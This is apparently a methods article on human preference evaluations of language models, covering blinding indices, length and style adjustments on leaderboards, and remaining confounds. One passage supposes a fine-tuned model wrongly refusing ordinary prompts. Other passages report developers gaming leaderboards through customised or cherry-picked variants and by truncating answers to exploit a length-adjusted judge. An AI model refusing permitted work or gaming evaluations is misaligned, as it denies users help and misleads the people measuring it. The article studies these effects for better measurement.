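index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

Suppose 100 raters each make one guess about the fine-tuned model, and 60 are correct, 25 are wrong and 15 are unsure. The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. A value of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 means correct and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong.

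In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) report that researchers often treat blinding as successful if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or more leniently between −0.3 and 0.3. They consider the confidence interval more informative. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the guesses were better than chance, but the index could be below 0.2 or above 0.3.

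Their review includes a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a human sonographer had made the first reading of a scan. For the AI readings, the cardiologists guessed correctly 557 times, guessed wrongly 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times, which gives an index of 0.07. For the evaluators who recognised ChatGPT's answers about medicines, the index would be between 0.97 and 1.

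*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that people who answer "don't know" may have a suspicion they prefer not to state. A team can ask them to guess anyway. In a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug, also in the review by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, researchers asked for a guess from participants who had said they didn't know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Of the 246 who guessed, 124 were right, almost exactly half, so as a group they didn't know which they were taking.

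Bang's index can mislead if raters guess the source of single answers instead of pairs. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives the example of an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, as did 36 of 45 who received a sham version. The index is 0.5 for the first group and −0.6 for the second, both far from zero, although the patients' guesses hardly depended on their treatment. The same could happen if raters assumed that every fluent answer came from the newer model. Asking about pairs avoids this because raters have to assign one answer to each condition.

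### When preference leads to a correct guess

The index can be above zero even if no rater recognised a model before voting. Many people expect a newer model to be better, so they may guess that the answer they preferred came from it. In the running example, the fine-tuned model won 60% of the votes. If every rater guessed this way, 60% of the guesses would be correct and 40% wrong, giving an index of 0.20.

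The team can check for this by looking at the 160 pairs that the baseline won. Raters who always guess that the answer they preferred came from the fine-tuned model will be wrong about all of these. If they correctly identify the fine-tuned model in 100 of them, they must have used another cue, such as its longer answers.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the drug-information study. The evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases and identified the chatbot at almost the same rate. They may have marked its answers down because they recognised them. But they also reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of its answers, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians', so they may have recognised the chatbot partly by its mistakes.

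Raters can also suspect that an answer came from an AI and still vote for it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired AI answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each pair, 100 annotators chose which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. The majority judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of the 134 pairs with unedited AI answers, but preferred it in 60.4% of them.

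The 93.3% figure overstates how often individual annotators were right. If each were right only 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 100 would still be right in about 97% of pairs.

Both questions also appeared on the same page, so thinking about which answer looked human may have changed which one the annotators endorsed. Those who disliked AI writing might have endorsed fewer AI answers than they otherwise would have. Others might have separated their two choices because they had been told to treat the questions separately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this priming. They could have measured it by having half of the annotators answer only the preference question.

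### What blinded raters still see

Even perfect blinding hides only the source of an answer. Raters still see its length, headings and tone, which can affect their votes whether or not they connect these features with a particular model.

The comments that Zou and colleagues collected include an example of raters reacting to an answer's length without knowing which system wrote it. One prompt asked which of two formulas for transposing a product of matrices was correct. The baseline answered correctly, then explained the rule at length and worked through an example. One blinded rater gave this answer 3 out of 10 and called it "too verbose and repetitive". Another gave it 8 and praised its thoroughness.

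## Adjusting for length after the votes are in

A team that didn't match answer lengths beforehand can use its existing votes to estimate how often each condition would win if neither tended to produce longer answers. The estimate depends on assumptions that the team can't fully test with those votes.

### Splitting the votes by length

In the running example, the fine-tuned model won 240 of 400 comparisons. The team now counts the words in every answer and splits the pairs into two groups.

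| Fine-tuned model's answer | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the baseline's | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Shorter than the baseline's | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All pairs | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The overall 60% is an average in which the first group counts three times as much as the second. The length-balanced win rate gives both groups equal weight:

(65% + 45%) / 2 = 55%

Its standard error combines the random error of the two groups:

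½ × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 300 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.028

The 95% interval for the adjusted win rate runs from about 49% to 61%. The interval for the raw win rate, 55% to 65%, was entirely above 50%, so the evidence that raters prefer the fine-tuned model is weaker after the adjustment. The adjusted result doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the interval also includes 60%. If the same rates held in a study of about 500 votes, the interval would exclude 50%.

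The adjusted interval is wider because it depends heavily on the smaller group. The 100 pairs in which the fine-tuned model wrote less are a quarter of the data but account for about three quarters of the variance.

The drop from 60% to 55% is more certain than the 55% itself. The drop is a quarter of the 20-point difference between the groups, and its 95% interval is 2.2 to 7.8 points.

Yang and colleagues used the same calculation for the legal answers, but they had reversed the lengths within each pair, so the same tasks appeared in both groups. Here the two groups contain different prompts, so the fine-tuned model may have done worse in the second for reasons unrelated to length.

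### The same adjustment as a regression

A logistic regression can adjust for length and display side together. Suppose the software showed the fine-tuned model's answer on each side equally often in each group.

| Fine-tuned model's answer | Wins on the left | Wins on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 102 of 150 (68%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |
| Shorter | 24 of 50 (48%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

The regression has one term for the condition, one for length and one for side:

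log-odds that the fine-tuned model wins = *c* + *l* × *L* + *d* × *S*

*L* is +1 if the fine-tuned model's answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. *S* is +1 if the fine-tuned model's answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Statistical software finds the values of *c*, *l* and *d* that make the observed votes most probable.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *c* (condition) | 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.44 |
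| *l* (length) | 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| *d* (side) | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.33 |

The condition coefficient, *c*, is the fine-tuned model's log-odds of winning when neither length nor side favours it. It corresponds to a win rate of 55.2%, almost the same as the length-balanced figure.

The model adds the length coefficient, *l*, to an answer's log-odds of winning if the answer is the longer of the two, and subtracts *l* if it is the shorter. Being the longer answer instead of the shorter one therefore raises the log-odds by 2*l*, or 0.82, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.3.

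The side coefficient, *d*, is the order effect from the Davidson and Beaver model. Here it slightly favours the response on the left, but its interval includes zero. Leaving it out would barely change the other two coefficients, because the sides are balanced and the effect is small.

Adding the three coefficients gives predicted log-odds of 0.21 + 0.41 + 0.13 = 0.75 for a longer answer on the left. This is a win rate of 68%, which matches the table. With more than two conditions, the difference between two Bradley-Terry strengths replaces *c*. Researchers usually replace *L* with one of several measures of how much longer one answer is.

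### Early length control in summaries

In an early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models on human votes to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The models learned to write longer summaries within that limit, so some of their wins may have come from length.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, using the identity of the two sources, such as a model or a human writer, and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set this logarithm to zero to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length. For their largest model against summaries by the posts' own authors, the adjustment lowered the win rate by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained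 only on human-written summaries.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a similar method for models trained on either human or AI votes. Human raters compared both kinds of model with a baseline that lacked this training.

| Task | Training votes from | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Humans | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI | 71% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue | Humans | 64% | 61% |
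| Helpful dialogue | AI | 63% | 61% |

Adjusting for length removed more than half of each trained model's margin above a 50% win rate on summaries, but made little difference for dialogue. The trained models' summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline's.

The adjusted figures may be less stable than the raw ones. A second set of results for summaries again compares a model trained on human votes with the baseline. The model's raw win rate is almost the same as in the first set, at 74%, but its adjusted rate is 67% instead of 61%.

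Researchers can also ask raters to allow for length themselves. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings, so the researchers saw no need to adjust for it. With these instructions, raters judge which summary is better for its length, so a reader might still prefer the losing summary because it covers more.

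### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the regression to correct an automated judge. AlpacaEval's original designers had not adjusted for length because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. One GPT-4 model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

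Their formula for the log-odds that model *m* beats the baseline *b* on prompt *x* has three parts:

log-odds = (θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ × tanh((length<sub>m</sub> − length<sub>b</sub>) / *s*) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) × γ<sub>x</sub>

The first part is the difference in strength between the two models. The second is the length effect, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. This assumes that lengthening an already longer answer brings little extra benefit. The third part accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline, since one model may have a bigger advantage on hard prompts than on easy ones.

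To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero, calculated the chance of winning on each prompt and averaged the results. The GPT-4 model's win rate then varied only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one.

The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Arena's model rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although a change this large could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.07). Arena's rankings came from human votes that had not yet been adjusted for length. The result therefore suggests that the adjusted judge agreed more closely with people's votes, which reflected any preference they had for longer answers. It isn't evidence that the same adjustment makes human votes more accurate.

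### Arena's style control

In August 2024, LMSYS applied the idea to Arena's human votes and called it style control. It added four differences between the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression: the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature it calculated

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and rescaled the result so that the coefficients would be comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 20/1,020, or 0.02.

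| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer than its equally strong rival would win about 56% of the time, assuming length was rescaled in the usual way, by its standard deviation. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

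The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, although length had the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficients and how much its answers differ in length and formatting from other models' answers. On the harder prompts, adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh.

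LMSYS described the analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### How Arena adjusts its rankings now

Arena still uses style control. Its FAQ cites style control as an example of how it adds features to the Bradley-Terry model, and its released ranking software includes code for it. In 2026 the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new Gemini model was missing from the published style-controlled data, and a member of Arena's team added the model.

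Arena doesn't apply the same adjustment everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for web-search models has used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default since August 2025. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat and wanted to study the difference first.

In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt a user's conversation with a single model. It found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The left-side term corresponds to *d* in the running example.

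LMArena has also extended the list of style features. For example, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes its analysis of emojis and emotional tone.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies a similar adjustment to votes from the company's own chat application, where people have ordinary conversations and can switch between models. The application occasionally invites them to compare two answers, and they can decline before seeing either. One answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a different model. Both appear on screen as they are generated, without model names.

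The user can prefer the left or right answer, or call both good or both bad. Scale AI counts "both good" and "both bad" as ties. After the vote, the application reveals the models' names and continues the conversation from the winning answer. When choosing the second model, the software is designed to favour pairs with few votes, so that the most popular models don't dominate the data.

Most of the votes come from occasional users. About 60% of participants have judged three pairs or fewer. Their prompts are mostly everyday questions and conversation, and only 12.4% are about coding.

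The raw votes show a strong length effect. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add up to 100%, probably because of ties. If ties make up the other 13%, counting each as half a win gives win rates of about 26.5% and 73.5%.

Scale AI's basic regression includes a constant term and an adjustment for whether a model was already part of the conversation. The full version also adjusts for differences in token count, loading time and the number of Markdown elements (such as headings, lists and bold text). A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several can share a rank.

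| Model | No style adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

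The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length adjustment. OpenAI's o3 gained from the formatting adjustment because its answers often had no Markdown.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, which surprised the researchers. Scale AI suggests that people may see a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, or that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. The regression already accounts for each model's average strength, so the explanation can't simply be that better models are slower. But a model may take longer on prompts where extra reasoning improves its answer, and users may be voting for the better answer.

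A later result from Scale AI makes it less likely that users often vote for an answer because they waited longer for it. GPT-5's rank fell as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, both before and after style control. More reasoning normally means a longer wait, so if users did favor slower answers, something else about the high-effort answers must have outweighed that preference.

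### What the adjusted number means

Suppose the fine-tuned model in the running example learned to add opening hours and train times to its travel plans. These details make the plans longer and more useful. Length is then a mediator, and comparing answers of equal length removes part of a real benefit. The adjusted 55% therefore understates the improvement, while the raw 60% is a fair measure of it.

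Now suppose the model learned to restate each question and end with an unnecessary summary. If raters mistake the extra length for thoroughness, the adjustment removes bias, and 55% better reflects how much the content improved.

Both explanations could produce the same votes, 195 wins in 300 and 45 in 100. A regression on condition, length and side can't distinguish between them because its data don't show whether the extra words were useful. More votes of the same kind wouldn't help. The team has to examine the answers' text, for example by asking new raters to judge trimmed versions or by having an expert mark the sentences a user would miss if they were cut.

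A controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when a mediator is held fixed. Dubois and colleagues describe their adjusted win rate as one, treating length as an undesirable mediator. That is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard whose automated judge rewards wordiness, but it rests on a decision about which causes of a win should count, which can't be settled from the data.

SEAL Showdown adjusts for a possible confounder, formatting, and a possible mediator, loading time, in the same regression. o3's answers lacked formatting because of how its developer's software delivered the text, and Scale AI had chosen not to ask for Markdown. Adjusting for formatting estimates how o3 would do with ordinary formatting. Claude's extended thinking takes longer to load partly because of the extra reasoning. Adjusting for loading time lowered Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh,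 and may have removed some of the benefit of thinking for longer.

The adjusted figure also doesn't predict how well the fine-tuned model would do if the team asked it to write less. The regression uses answers, some of them short, that the model wrote without that instruction. With it, the model might leave out important points, or it might drop only the repetition and do better than 55%.

### When short answers are bad for other reasons

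Even if the team is sure it wants to remove the effect of length, the regression may estimate that effect badly. The fine-tuned model usually writes more than the baseline, so the 100 pairs in which it wrote less are unusual. Suppose that in 20 of them it wrongly refused to answer and lost every time because the refusals didn't help, not because they were short.

Without those 20 pairs, the fine-tuned model won 45 of the remaining 80 comparisons in the second group, or 56%. The length-balanced win rate for the 380 pairs without refusals would be (65% + 56%) / 2, or about 61%. The original calculation counted the losses from refusals as evidence that raters dislike short answers, so it lowered the model's win rate too much. The team should keep the refusals in its raw win rate, since users would see them too, but report them separately when it estimates a length effect.

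A developer could exploit the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's poor answers to a few characters and left the good ones at full length. The regression then treated the poor answers' losses as an effect of length and predicted a much higher win rate for answers of equal length. The win rate was 3.7% without length adjustment, 25.9% with it, and 12.2% when the adjustment included a penalty for large length coefficients. The simple length-balanced win rate was even easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 percentage points.

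### One length effect for every prompt

The regression in the running example has one length coefficient, which treats extra length as equally helpful on every prompt. If extra length raises the log-odds of winning by 0.8 for requests for explanations and has no effect for quick factual questions, a single coefficient might come out near 0.4, making the adjustment too small for explanations and too large for factual questions. Arena's decision to treat its search leaderboard differently shows that this can matter in practice.

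The effect of length can also differ between the systems being compared. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score news summaries from 1 to 7 and estimated how much 100 extra characters would raise the score for each source. The estimate was 1.28 points for a model whose summaries averaged 166 characters, but 0.14 for the human-written reference summaries, which averaged 314. Extra length may be more useful when a summary is very short.

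A team can give each type of prompt its own length coefficient. However, 400 votes are enough for only a few types, and the team should choose them before looking at the results, since some way of grouping the prompts will usually produce a favourable answer by chance.

### The shape of the length effect

The regression also needs a rule for turning two lengths into one number. The table compares four possible rules, the last of which uses a standard deviation of 200 words.

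| Lengths in words | Difference | Difference / sum | Log of the ratio | tanh(difference / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 900 and 300 | 600 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.995 |

The first and last rules treat the top two rows as identical, while the middle two treat the gap in the first row as much bigger than the gap in the second. All four assume that lengthening the longer answer never reduces its advantage. But in the multilingual study *PARIKSHA*, raters' preference for the longer answer fell once the gap passed 100 words.

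*RLAIF vs. RLHF* used the ratio of the lengths without taking its logarithm. Equal lengths give a ratio of 1, so an answer twice as long as the other is 1 away from equality, while an answer half as long is only 0.5 away. Swapping the two models can therefore change the result. This may partly explain why the adjustment moved the comparison between the two trained models from 50% to 47%, even though their summaries had almost the same average length. The paper warns that the method works only if the regression has captured the true relationship between length and preference, and describes training the models to write summaries of similar length as a sounder approach.

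Since nobody knows the right rule in advance, a team should try two or three. If the adjusted win rate is 55% under one rule and 59% under another, the team should report both.

### Too few pairs with the lengths reversed

An adjustment for length needs enough pairs in which the usually wordier condition produced the shorter answer. Suppose the fine-tuned model had written the longer answer in 380 of the 400 pairs, and had won 247 of those and 9 of the other 20. Its win rates would still be 65% and 45%, and its length-balanced win rate would still be 55%, but the 95% interval for the length-balanced rate would now run from 44% to 66%.

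If the fine-tuned model's answer were longer in all 400 pairs, the team couldn't calculate a length-balanced win rate. A regression on the size of the length difference would still produce an estimate for equal lengths, by extending the trend from pairs with large gaps to a gap of zero. Its confidence interval wouldn't account for the possibility that the assumed shape of the trend is wrong, so it could be much too narrow.

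The team should therefore report how many pairs fall on each side and how many are close in length. If there are too few, it can generate new answers with a length target and collect more votes. Because the target changes how the answers are written, the team should analyse the new votes separately before combining them with the old ones.

### Reporting raw and adjusted results together

A team should publish both figures, because they answer different questions. For the running example, the results could look like this:

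| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 60% | 55% to 65% | How often do raters prefer the fine-tuned model's answers as it normally writes them? |
| Length-balanced win rate | 55% | 49% to 61% | How often would they prefer them if each model wrote the longer answer equally often? |

If the team wants to claim that fine-tuning improved the answers apart from making them longer, it should give the adjusted figure more attention and check what the extra words contain. It should choose its main figure before anyone counts the votes.

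The report should also give the win rates for the two groups, 65% of 300 and 45% of 100, so that readers can repeat the calculation or choose a different weighting. LMSYS and Scale AI published ranks with and without their adjustments. A reader who saw only the style-controlled list would not know that Grok-2 mini, in 18th place, had been joint sixth in the raw votes.

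## Confounds that remain after these controls

Suppose the team in the running example has used every control described so far, from identical settings to length adjustment. It then repeats the study with more votes, and the fine-tuned model's length-balanced win rate is still 55%, now with an interval entirely above 50%. The fine-tuning may have improved the content, but other features of the text, the interface or the group of raters could produce the same result.

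### Headings, lists and bold type

Headings and lists help readers find the main points, and they make an answer look organised before anyone has read it. Matching or adjusting for length doesn't remove this advantage, because a 300-word answer can be one dense paragraph or six bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers with lists, which is consistent with the results of Arena's style control.

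Voters may also favor better presentation over correctness. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people submit their own data and two AI systems each write a full report on it. Users then vote without knowing which system wrote which report. Three automated judges also compared 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, but users chose it in 40.5%.

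The users may still have cared about correctness. With 37 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 56%, which is consistent with users choosing each kind of report equally often. The judges themselves decided which reports were "more correct", so their preference for those reports is less surprising.

To control for formatting, a team can remove all of it, but this hides part of what the training did. Alternatively, the team can ask both models for the same layout and count the headings and lists to check that they complied. Requiring plain text can put the model that makes better use of lists at a disadvantage, because a recipe, for example, is harder to follow as a single paragraph.

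### Warmth, emoji and flattery

A friendly answer may put the rater in a better mood or seem more willing to help. In April 2025, LMArena tried to measure this by adding emoji and tone to its style control, an extension it called sentiment control. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. LMArena instructed it to judge only the chatbot's style, however cheerful or sad the topic. LMArena then ran the regression twice, once with all the style features and once with only emoji and tone.

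| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

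Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but length had more than five times the weight of any tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings after the adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Emoji had almost no separate effect, but voters may still respond to them. The tone classifier probably rates a response with a row of emoji as very positive, so the tone coefficients may include some of the effect of emoji.

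LMArena also published raw win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. These win rates don't control for which models wrote the answers, so a strong model with a positive tone would raise the figures for positive answers.

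The regression adjusts for each model's average strength, but LMArena notes that the analysis is still observational. For example, a refusal may sound more negative than a helpful answer from the same model, and voters may reject it because it didn't help them.

*HumT DumT* (2025) seems to point the other way. It scored answers in several preference datasets by how human-like their tone was, and people generally preferred the less human-like ones. In PRISM, the preferred answers scored 4% lower. The pattern held in every topic except greetings, where people preferred slightly more human-like replies. The two findings are compatible if voters like enthusiasm but dislike a chatbot that talks as if it were a person. For example, "Great question! Here are five ideas" is cheerful without sounding especially human.

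The effect of flattery probably depends on who is voting. Praise for a clever question may please the person who asked it, but a paid rater reading someone else's prompt has less reason to be pleased.

The team can test whether tone affects votes by having an editor or another model rewrite a sample of answers in a neutral tone, then collecting new votes on those answers. The rewriting may change more than tone, though. In a reply to someone whose dog has just died, warmth is also part of a good answer, so removing it would make the comparison less useful.

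### Confident wording

Raters who can't tell whether a statement is true may judge it by how confidently it is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023, later presented at ICLR 2024). They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some answers came from models told to be cautious and uncertain, and others from models told to be authoritative and persuasive.

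Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers checked a smaller sample. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
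| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' ranking was the reverse of the researchers', with the fewest errors found in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The rate of errors the crowd workers found was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones.

The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

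Separate groups rated quality and assertiveness, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may come across as more assertive.

Later work suggests that people mainly dislike hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four preference datasets. Phrases of uncertainty, such as "I think it's", appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly less common in preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%, so plain statements with neither kind of phrase did best.

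In the same paper, 25 people saw only the opening words of a chatbot's answer about an obscure capital city and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began confidently, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People therefore seem to take an unqualified statement as a confident one.

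Marking down hedged answers can be good judgment if the hedges are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns changed little. When the AI system chose where to hedge, it also hedged on some correct turns, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in that second version were not statistically significant overall, but they show how a model that rightly expresses doubt could lose votes on answers that turn out to be correct. Reward models have a similar problem; *One Bias After Another* found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

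The team could ask raters to judge accuracy separately from overall quality, but Hosking and colleagues found that raters struggle to keep the two apart. Raters who saw an answer written for a different prompt correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. Having a specialist check a sample of the claims is more reliable, but it is slow, and many prompts have no single correct answer.

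### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *llama 4*. This version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It wasn't the version Meta released to the public. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had described the tested version as optimised for conversation, and Arena had no specific rule against customised versions.

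After users raised questions, Arena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then tested the standard release, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

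The voting procedure had worked as designed. Voters didn't know which model they were choosing, and they preferred the experimental version's answers. Treating the result as a measure of the public release was a mistake because the public release was a different version.

The fall from second to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because customising the model may also have changed the content of its answers. The Decoder also notes that leaderboard scores were often very close, so a small change could move a model many places. With style control, the experimental version lost only three places. That adjustment covered length and formatting but not tone, and Arena's later sentiment control also lowered the model's rank.

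Arena allowed some developers to test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena before the release of Llama 4. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose the team in the running example makes 27 versions of its model, each of which would win 50% of votes in the long run, and tests each one with 400 votes. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of 27 independent results is on average about two standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring version would therefore score about 55% by luck.

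The team can avoid this by collecting new votes on the version it picks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes a similar rule now in use, under which the score of a model that was tested anonymously is preliminary until the public release has enough fresh votes. The developer of a model with a preliminary score must also confirm in writing that the release will be identical to the tested version, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Developers may still test several variants, and although fresh votes correct for luck, they don't stop a developer from picking the variant whose style voters like best.

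### Loading speed, raw symbols and scrolling

If answers appear as the models write them, the rater will probably read the faster model's answer first, whichever side it is on, so randomising the sides no longer randomises the reading order. A rater may also grow impatient with the slower model, or take the delay as a sign of careful work, as users of SEAL Showdown may have done.

In *DSArena*, where a report took 12 minutes on average, the slower report won 69% of comparisons. A longer run also gives a model more time for analysis, so most of these users probably weren't voting for the delay itself. Some users stopped an unfinished run after the other report was ready, and 81% of these stops came within ten minutes. If the people who stopped a run were less likely to vote, the votes understate how much users dislike waiting.

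The usual remedy is to show both answers only when both are finished, as Copilot Arena did. The rater then can't tell which model was slower, but always has to wait for it. If one model takes 10 seconds and the other takes 60, the rater starts reading 50 seconds later than if the faster answer were shown straight away. Over 400 such pairs, this adds more than five and a half hours. On a public website, some visitors will leave, especially on prompts that take a long time to answer.

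A team with a fixed list of prompts can generate every answer in advance so that raters don't have to wait. The votes then won't reflect response speed, but users of the finished product will still have to wait, so the team should report each model's response time separately.

Raw Markdown on raters' screens is a confound that is easier to prevent. Chatbots mark bold text with asterisks and headings with hash signs, which the rating software is supposed to turn into formatting. If it doesn't, raters see stray symbols, and the model that uses more formatting looks worse. The team should check a sample of each model's answers on the screens raters will use. The sample should include tables and formulas, which often fail to display correctly even when headings work.

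Long answers can also run past the bottom of the screen. A rater who votes without scrolling may miss a mistake in the last paragraph or the only useful suggestion, so hiding that text can help or hurt the longer answer. Adjusting for length may not capture this well, because the effect begins abruptly where the screen fills, say at 300 words, while a typical regression models it as changing smoothly with length. The software can require raters to reach the end of both answers before voting, but they may still scroll past text without reading it.

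### Who votes, and under what conditions

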